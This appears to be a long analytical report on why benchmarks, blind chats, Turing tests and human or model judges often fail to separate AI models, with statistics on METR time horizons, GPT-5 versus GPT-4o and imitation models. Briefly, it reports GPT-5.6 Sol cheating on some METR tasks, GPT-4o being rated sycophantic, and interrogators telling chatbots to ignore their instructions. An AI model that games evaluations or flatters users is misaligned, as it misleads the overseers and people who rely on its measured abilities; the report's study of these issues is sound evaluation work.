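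More tokens can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models when the tasks are easy enough for the weaker ones to catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that larger models gain more per token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models benefit more on easier ones. A tight token budget can also make a comparison possible. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks because, without it, models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. The cap moves scores away from the ceiling, but the results then understate what models can do with a larger budget.

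### GPT-5 and GPT-4o

Several of these limits applied at once in 2025, when people compared OpenAI's new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o a day later after users complained that the new model was cold. The difference looked large on benchmarks. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a test of real-world coding, while GPT-4o scored 30.8%.

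An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models without knowing which was which. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5, while many still chose GPT-4o. These users may not be typical, and each test had at most 20 rounds. In 20 rounds, a user with no preference would get a split of 12 to 8 or more uneven about half the time.

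The website used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, and it told both models to give short, unformatted replies. The developer explained that otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which." That was a sensible precaution against bias, but it also removed differences in length, layout and depth that users might have cared about.

Surge AI ran a more careful study, in which 490 paid evaluators held 850 blind conversations with the two models. Surge AI also used the non-reasoning GPT-5, chose topics that bring out personality, such as sensitive advice, venting and casual chat, and left out science and advanced reasoning. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. This 5-point lead could easily be chance, because its 95% margin of error is about 6.4 points either way, though Surge AI calls it a clear preference.

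The more detailed labels in the same study did show a difference between the models. Evaluators marked GPT-4o as sycophantic, or too flattering, in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. They also found GPT-4o less robotic. The two models had different strengths, which partly cancelled out in the overall preference.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* collects votes from people during their ordinary conversations with chatbots. Its published rankings don't include GPT-4o, so they can't settle the comparison directly, but they include GPT-5 with and without reasoning. After an adjustment for style, the non-reasoning version shared first place among 22 entries. The reasoning version came 14th, 19th and 21st at low, medium and high effort. Without the adjustment, it came 18th, 18th and 20th, so its decline with effort is less clear than its low ranking.

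The format may have hidden GPT-5's improvement in these results. The blind website and Surge AI both left out the reasoning version, and Surge AI also left out the subjects where reasoning should help most. Neither test could show whether GPT-5 was better at hard problems.

Alternatively, GPT-5 may have improved at things that people don't look for in a chat. The Scale AI results support this, because voters did see the reasoning version and still tended to prefer other models. It did no better on coding prompts, and it lost to most rivals when Scale AI asked people to write prompts specifically to test the models. This voting format clearly separated the models but ranked them in a different order from the benchmarks, which suggests that it was measuring something else.

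Both readings are probably partly right, since they concern different versions of GPT-5 and different uses. A company choosing a model for friendly conversation could reasonably treat GPT-4o and the non-reasoning GPT-5 as close. Someone choosing a model for difficult programming would learn little from any of the three comparisons, because coding questions in a chat may be easy and voters may not run the code. Surge AI and Scale AI both sell human evaluation, so they have a commercial interest in results that show a gap between benchmark scores and what people prefer. An evaluator could check whether the format hid a gain by giving both models, with and without reasoning, hard questions with checkable answers and asking people to rate the same replies.

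## Short tasks

Many jobs are long chains of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. A test of only one or two steps may show almost no difference between two models, even if one can finish far longer jobs than the other.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. It completes two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps with probability p^t. To find the length that it completes with probability *s*, set p^t = s and take logarithms of both sides:

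t = ln(s) / ln(p)

If model A gets 99% of steps right and model B gets 99.9% right, A has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69), and B has the same chance of completing about 693. Because B makes a tenth as many errors per step, it can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

| Steps in the task | Model A completes | Model B completes | Gap (points) |
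|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The gap between the two models' success rates is largest at about 255 steps. At 5,000 steps both models fail almost every task, and if each attempted 100 such tasks, there would be about an even chance that both scored zero. For two models with nearly equal error rates, the gap is largest when the number of steps is roughly one divided by the error rate, where each model completes about 37% of tasks. Evaluators rarely know the error rates in advance, so testing a range of task lengths is safer than testing only one.

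Telling A from B takes roughly 1,050 one-step items per model but only about nine 100-step tasks, according to the formula in the section on sample size. Those nine tasks contain 900 steps, so the total work is similar. Under these assumptions, a long task mainly puts more chances to fail into each result. Long tasks have a further advantage when the later steps are harder than the first, because a one-step test would not measure that added difficulty.

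The same arithmetic can make progress look slower than it is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main argument against judging progress by short tests. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a point. A chart of one-step scores would flatten while the length of task that models could finish kept doubling.

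### Adding up a list of numbers

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the Gemma3 family, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

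All the models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models went many more turns without a mistake than the smaller ones. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about an even chance of getting through 69, so its accuracy over the first 15 turns must have averaged about 95.5% or less.

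One reason may be that the first turn is easier than the others. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. A one-step version of this test would therefore leave out most of the arithmetic.

To see what else lowered accuracy, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text the model has to read. The more errors they inserted, the lower accuracy fell. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the text it reads. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history but still did worse when the history contained errors.

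Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The cause is uncertain. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning from the history may have protected them.

A second experiment gave models the whole list of words at once and found the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. In these 2025 results, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula held, accuracy per step would be 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.948% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and telling them apart on single additions would take tens of thousands of test items.

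### When the formula's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that models never correct themselves. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some departures from them widen the gap while others narrow it.

When accuracy falls, the task lengths that best separate the models become shorter. Suppose a long history makes both models in the table five times as likely to get a step wrong, which raises the error rate to 5% for A and 0.5% for B. The largest gap is still about 70 points, but it occurs at around 50 steps instead of 255. If only the weaker model gets worse, the gap widens.

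Self-conditioning affects a model only after its first mistake. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from that point, so self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's unbroken runs were so short. In a task where the model could still recover, or where the evaluator gave credit for each correct step, self-conditioning would widen the gap between a model prone to it and one that isn't.

Longer tasks do less to separate weak models from strong ones when errors cluster in particular tasks. In an extreme case, model A fails every step of 1% of tasks, model B fails every step of 0.1%, and neither makes any other errors. Their accuracy per step is the same as before, but they score 99% and 99.9% however long the tasks are.

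Real errors lie between this case and independence. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

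Self-correction can widen or close the gap between two models on long tasks. If both get 99% of steps right, but one later repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, they tie on a one-step test. On a 100-step task, they succeed about 37% of the time without the repairs and 90% with them. But if the other model gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs none of its mistakes, it does only as well on long tasks as the 99% model that repairs nine in ten, so the small gap between them on the one-step test is misleading.

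### METR's time horizon

Evaluators can compare tasks that have no countable steps by how long they take people to complete. The METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AISI's 80% horizon in the previous section is a stricter version of the same idea. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model runs, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

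METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, or estimates the time where it has no successful human attempt. Each model tries each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the curves in item response theory, but task difficulty is based on human time rather than the models' answers, and each model, rather than each item, has its own slope.

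| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, writes that it is "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in this range.

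The measure easily separates GPT-4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the intervals of the top three models overlap heavily. This overlap does not show that the three models are equal, and a paired comparison on the same tasks would be more precise (see the section on sample size).

Longer tasks in METR's collection also tend to be harder. METR excludes work that people could easily split up, so it counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that standard, adding up 2,000 numbers is not a long task either. A model can therefore reach a longer horizon by making fewer slips or by solving problems that a weaker model can't solve at all.

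Human time also does not translate evenly into difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a test from three-minute tasks to half-hour ones would therefore do little to separate models. For the same reason, a tenfold difference in time horizon within that range reflects a much smaller difference in ability than one between 30 minutes and five hours.

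### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limit of the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. By February, METR (2026) described the new collection as "nearly saturated" in a progress report.

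Without enough long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on a few results. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, which lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it extended too far at the long end, where the collection had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it. A model that fails fewer very easy tasks could therefore rank below one that fails more.

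The same change nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon, from about 70 minutes to over two hours. If errors were constant and independent, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The ratio was about ten in the original fit and a little over four with the altered results. Some of the apparent departure from p^t therefore comes from the fitted curve, although the GPT-5 results show that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

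A few tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to just over seven hours. A few machine-learning tasks caused nearly all of the drop, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considers the high scores genuine.

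In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

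METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

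The growth rate seems more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3. But such an error would shift all the models together, so it would have little effect on their ranking.

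Longer and more open-ended tasks can also fail to separate models if they are so hard that every model fails. In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. If METR had scored the results only as useful or not, every model would have received zero. Its graded ratings, however, rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

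## Short conversations

In a short task, errors have few chances to compound. Short conversations also reveal little because most chats open with greetings and small talk, which nearly any fluent chatbot can handle. A chatbot can't repeat or contradict itself in its first message, and its ignorance of a subject doesn't show until someone asks about it.

Suppose two chatbots are equally good at small talk, but anyone who asks them both a hard question prefers the stronger one. If one conversation in ten includes such a question and people choose at random in the rest, the stronger chatbot wins 55% of the comparisons (10% plus half of 90%). Distinguishing 55% from an even split with 80% power takes about 780 comparisons. A longer conversation helps only if it makes a hard question more likely.

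### Six turns with BlenderBot

An experiment from the years before ChatGPT shows how preferences can change from turn to turn. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of using paid online workers to evaluate chatbots. In chats between a worker and a chatbot, the worker played a character described in two sentences. The worker's first message was always "Hi!", and the chat ended after each side had spoken six times. The five methods were:

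- choosing between two models' replies at every turn
- reading two finished chats, each between a person and a model, and choosing the better model
- doing the same with chats in which each model talked to itself
- rating one model's replies at every turn
- rating one model from 1 to 5 at the end of the chat

The researchers tried all five evaluation formats on three pairs of models. Each pair included the same BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, which they had trained on dialogues and set to write replies of at least 20 tokens. The other models were a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters, a version of the large model without the dialogue training, and a version without the minimum length.

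The table shows how often workers preferred the large BlenderBot's reply when they chose at every turn.

| Opponent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters | 26% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 62% | 48% |
| No dialogue training | 70% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 89% | 80% |
| No minimum length | 40% | 56% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 72% | 63% |

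An evaluator who stopped after one exchange would have concluded that the small model was clearly better than the large one. Smith and colleagues suggest that the small model did better at first simply because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much more often. Over the remaining five turns, the large model won 52% of choices.

The percentages in the first row are consistent with a sample of 39 conversations, so each turn's figure has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way, and the swings between 38% and 62% are weak evidence of any real change. The rise from 40% to 72% in the last row is unlikely to be chance.

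This method may still understate how much the later turns could reveal. The reply the worker chose became part of the conversation for both models, so each model was continuing a chat that the other model had partly written. This gave it fewer chances to repeat or contradict itself.

None of the five methods was best for all three pairs. The next table gives the large BlenderBot's win rates when workers were asked which model they would prefer for a long conversation. The first row leaves out the opening turn and counts the model that won more of the other turns as the winner of the chat.

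| Method | Against 90 million parameters | Against no dialogue training | Against no minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 49% | 93% | 74% |
| Choice between finished chats with people | 56% | 70% | 77% |
| Choice between finished self-chats | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| Rating at every turn | 59% | 64% | 55% |
| Rating at the end | 60% | 71% | 58% |

Smith and colleagues think people notice a nonsensical reply most easily while they are in the conversation, and a difference in length most easily when they compare two whole chats side by side. The differences between the small and large BlenderBots may have been subtle enough to show only over a whole chat. However, the end-of-chat ratings came from fewer than 70 conversations per model on average and varied more between batches than the other methods' results.

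It's also unclear how much the two models differed in quality. Smith and colleagues expected the large model to be better, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. They left out the early turns partly because doing so increased its lead. But an earlier study using self-chats found no significant difference between the two sizes. If people liked both models about equally, 48% was an accurate result.

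The end-of-chat ratings are some evidence that the models differed. Workers gave the large model 4.49 out of 5 for sounding human and the small one 3.94, a gap of more than two standard errors. Asking workers to choose at every turn therefore probably missed a real difference. But a model with 30 times as many parameters isn't necessarily better to talk to, and without an independent measure of quality, it is unclear how large a gap the best method should have found.

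### Five minutes with ELIZA and GPT-4.5

The near tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o at the start of this report comes from another short format. In Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, each human interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Messages were limited to 300 characters and games to five minutes. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

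A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | No | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 125 |

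The persona prompt told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt without the persona still told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and it included recent news.

The difference between GPT-4o and ELIZA has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, so the data don't show that they were equally convincing. But Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier online test, with 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5.

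Small samples partly explain why the test failed to separate ELIZA from the newer models. Jones and Bergen ran it on students and on users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. GPT-4.5 without a persona did not differ significantly from ELIZA in either group. With the groups combined, its 12-point lead would be significant in a simple statistical test (p ≈ 0.03).

### What the ELIZA check established

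Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a manipulation check. If a machine wins half its games, it may be imitating people perfectly, or the interrogators may be clicking at random. Attentive people should recognize ELIZA as a machine. Interrogators correctly chose the person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so random clicking can't explain why they did so much worse against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

The check shows that the test can detect one very large difference, between a person and a program from the 1960s. The test may still be unable to detect a smaller difference between a person and a good imitation, or to rank language models by ability.

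ELIZA's 23% is also hard to interpret. Some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA as the human, and it apparently won some games because it was so unlike a modern chatbot. One interrogator wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." If every wrong verdict had instead been an unlucky guess, interrogators would have been guessing in nearly half of ELIZA's games. GPT-4o's similar score could then be a floor effect, with attentive interrogators catching both machines every time and only the guessers choosing them.

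### Small talk and the wrong question

A lack of time can't fully explain the near tie. In the same five minutes, with only four messages a side, the test separated GPT-4.5 with a persona from GPT-4.5 without one by 37 points. The two versions had the same underlying knowledge and reasoning ability and differed mainly in their instructions.

GPT-4o's low score of 21% probably depended on its instructions too. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used five-minute chats with a single witness. In a replication of that test, GPT-4o with a persona prompt passed as human in 77% of its games. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an interrogator who talks to a single witness has a harder task, with no real person to compare the machine with.

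The interrogators also rarely asked questions that would let a more knowledgeable model stand out. In 61% of games they made small talk about daily life or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%).

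Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, and least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. The unusual questions may not have caused the better verdicts, because the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway. The students asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific users and were more accurate overall, but they were also more accurate with all but one of the other strategies.

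Harder questions wouldn't necessarily have helped the more capable model. Interrogators were looking for the human, so a model can lose by answering a difficult history question perfectly. One interrogator chose a witness because "They didn't know something that any AI should know," and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) points out that the persona prompt in the earlier single-witness test told the model that it wasn't very knowledgeable and was bad at mathematics.

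The best explanation for the tie between GPT-4o and ELIZA seems to be that they lost for different reasons. GPT-4o may have lost mostly because it sounded like a modern AI, and ELIZA because it couldn't hold a sensible conversation.

The scores without a persona may still reflect a real ability to work out how to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that requires. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 had the goal of passing as human and had presumably been trained on a great deal of slang, yet it did far better when a prompt told it how to act. A model that could work this out would score higher without a persona prompt, and the test would then measure an improvement in that ability, though not in knowledge or mathematics.

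Judges can also overlook clear differences in the text. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, studied this using single written answers to questions about short stories rather than using chats. A simple statistical model used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors to tell human answers from AI ones. It was right about 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers were only a little harder to tell from human ones.

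The 3,824 people in the study also did better than chance, but they were much worse at spotting GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's. They still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. More text of the same kind might not have helped people who relied on this clue.

### What fifteen minutes changed

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with a 15-minute limit and no longer let interrogators finish early. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead, along with LLaMA and ELIZA. The fairest comparison is with the five-minute games played by Prolific users.

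| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B with persona | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 16.8% |

In 15-minute conversations, interrogators still couldn't reliably pick the person over LLaMA or GPT-5. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not explain their original finding. This is a fair conclusion about whether the models can pass as human for that long, and they suggest trying an hour or more.

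The replication provides less evidence about the effect of duration, because the drop from 75.5% to 59.3% could come from the extra time, the change of model, or both. The results for LLaMA and ELIZA are more useful because those two machines stayed the same. Their win rates were each about ten percentage points lower in the longer games. Neither drop is significant alone (p ≈ 0.1 for each), but a simple test that combines them gives p ≈ 0.02. Extra time may have helped interrogators somewhat, although the two experiments also used different participants and numbers of rounds.

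Tripling the length of the games from five minutes to 15 helped interrogators spot machines, but it barely changed the measured gap between LLaMA and ELIZA. LLaMA's lead was 37 points in the five-minute games and 39 in the longer ones, because both win rates fell by about the same amount. The estimated change in the gap has a margin of about 17 points either way, so the data can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 15-minute games also didn't separate GPT-5 from the older LLaMA model, which finished less than four points behind it.

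The number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy in the 15-minute games. In the five-minute games, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMA when the game lasted longer, but less accurate against ELIZA. The ELIZA result may have arisen because interrogators could stop early, and those who recognised a crude chatbot at once had no reason to continue. Early stopping makes it risky to estimate the effect of time by comparing short and long games within one experiment.

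Two other experiments found better detection in longer chats, but neither isolates the effect of time. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) tested a very small Llama model in a two-minute chat with one partner and in a five-minute chat with a person and the model side by side. The share of correct verdicts rose from 68% in the shorter chat to 93% in the longer one when the model had no persona prompt, and from 44% to 71% when it had one.

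For the longer version, Rahimov and colleagues also added a quiz to remove inattentive people and a bonus for correct verdicts, so any of these changes could have helped. The partner in the two-minute chats was always the AI, so a suspicious person who called everyone a machine would have scored 100%. The longer format again did little to separate the two versions of the model, which were 24 points apart in the short chats and 22 in the long ones, though each percentage is based on only 29 to 41 people.

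Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. Interrogators took about 14 minutes on average and correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers suggest that short limits may explain why models passed in other studies, but they found no significant relationship between a game's duration and the interrogator's accuracy. Interrogators made only one error against GPT-4-Turbo, so there was almost no variation in accuracy in those games that duration could explain.

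The prompt may have mattered as much as the length of the conversation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language and write at most two sentences, but also to make frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's results show that a model can do badly in a five-minute conversation if its instructions don't produce the right style.

The 15-minute experiment didn't include no-persona models, so it can't show whether more time would separate GPT-4o from ELIZA. To find out, an evaluator would have to randomly assign interrogators to five- or fifteen-minute chats, using the same two machines and prompts for both lengths. If the longer chats raised GPT-4o's win rate to 32% and left ELIZA's at 22%, the evaluator would need about 300 games with each machine to show that the two differed. The extra time could also lower GPT-4o's win rate by giving it more chances to show how much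 it knows.

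## The skill of the judge

Hard questions and long conversations can't separate two models if the judge doesn't recognise the better answer. Suppose the stronger model's answer is better on a share *p* of prompts, and the judge identifies the better answer with probability *q*, whichever model wrote it. The stronger model gets the vote when its answer is better and the judge is right, or when its answer is worse and the judge is wrong:

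observed win rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the table, *p* is set to 80%. The last column gives the number of votes needed to distinguish the win rate from an even split with 80% power.

| Judge's accuracy | Observed win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 22 |
| 90% | 74% | 34 |
| 75% | 65% | 87 |
| 60% | 56% | 540 |
| 55% | 53% | 2,200 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

If a judge is right with probability *q*, the judge's errors multiply the stronger model's lead over a 50% win rate by 2*q* − 1. A judge who is right 60% of the time reduces the lead to a fifth, so the comparison needs 25 times as many votes as it would with a perfect judge.

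Several judges can do better than one if they make different mistakes. With independent errors, a majority of three judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 65% of the time. Language models often make the same mistakes, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by Jev Choice, a cheaper kind of automatic judge. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96–97% of their verdicts, and their median repeated it in at least 82 of the 84 cases. (When every judge disagrees with the label, the label itself may sometimes be wrong.)

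### A preference for style

The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes favour neither model. Suppose that the judge decides half the votes correctly and gives the other half to the more polished answer, which always comes from the weaker model. This judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, but the stronger model wins only 40% of the votes. If the judge were equally accurate but made random mistakes, the stronger model would win 56%.

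If judges tend to prefer the weaker model, collecting more votes makes the wrong ranking more convincing. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and an evaluator might attribute the result to chance. With 10,000 votes, the margin is about one point, and the ranking looks certain.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge whose verdicts agree with the truth at a rate *r* can move a model's score by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. The judge in the example moves the score by this maximum, from 80% to 40%. Agreement rates alone therefore guarantee the right order only if two models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). For a judge with 85% agreement, the difference must exceed 30 points, and for models two points apart, agreement must exceed 99%. Most judges won't come near the worst case, but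 a high agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

One experiment suggests that style can hide a large difference in knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They then asked 71 crowdworkers to compare the small models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the small models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

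Tests with definite answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 20% before the imitation training and 15% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. But the imitators had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitators also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the model before imitation training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. In one example, an imitator's comparison of two machine-learning methods had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely inaccurate.

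Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss errors in confident, well-organised answers. The choice of prompts and the scoring probably also contributed to the near tie. The researchers had removed coding and non-English prompts because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, which was sensible but excluded a kind of task on which the imitators were much weaker. The 70% figure also counts ties in the imitators' favour, so a judge who saw no difference and always chose "equal" would have produced 100%.

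The factual tests used different questions from the crowdworkers' comparison, and some of the comparison's 255 prompts may have required little knowledge. Experts would have to rate the same pairs of answers to show how much the crowdworkers missed. GPT-4 also judged the imitators, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people who evaluated several chatbots often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Some arenas now adjust their rankings for style, but adjusting for length and layout doesn't help voters identify factual errors.

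### Expert judges

Experts can separate leading models on work that most crowdworkers couldn't assess. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business experts, who wrote 413 detailed questions about decisions facing European executives, each based on a real case. For each question, two experts independently assessed anonymous answers from six models. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, checked it against a list of requirements and ranked the answers by preference. The assessments took more than 4,000 hours in all.

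| Model | Average rank | Average mark | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.13 | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.24 | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.73 | 3.64 | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.18 | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 4.87 | 3.04 | 37.8% |

All three methods ranked the models in the same order. The difference in average marks between each model and the next was highly significant, and a random sample of 100 questions was typically enough to separate every neighbouring pair at *p* < 0.01. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because the same experts used all three methods.

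Experts often disagreed. The average Kendall's τ between two experts' preference rankings was 0.34, so they ordered about 67% of pairs of answers the same way. If they shared one standard and made independent mistakes, each expert would order a pair correctly about 79% of the time, because 0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67. At that level of accuracy, grading each of 413 questions twice is enough to average out much of the disagreement.

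The experts don't seem to have rewarded length. The correlation between an answer's length and its mark was only 0.09, and GPT-5.5's very long answers got relatively poor marks for communication.

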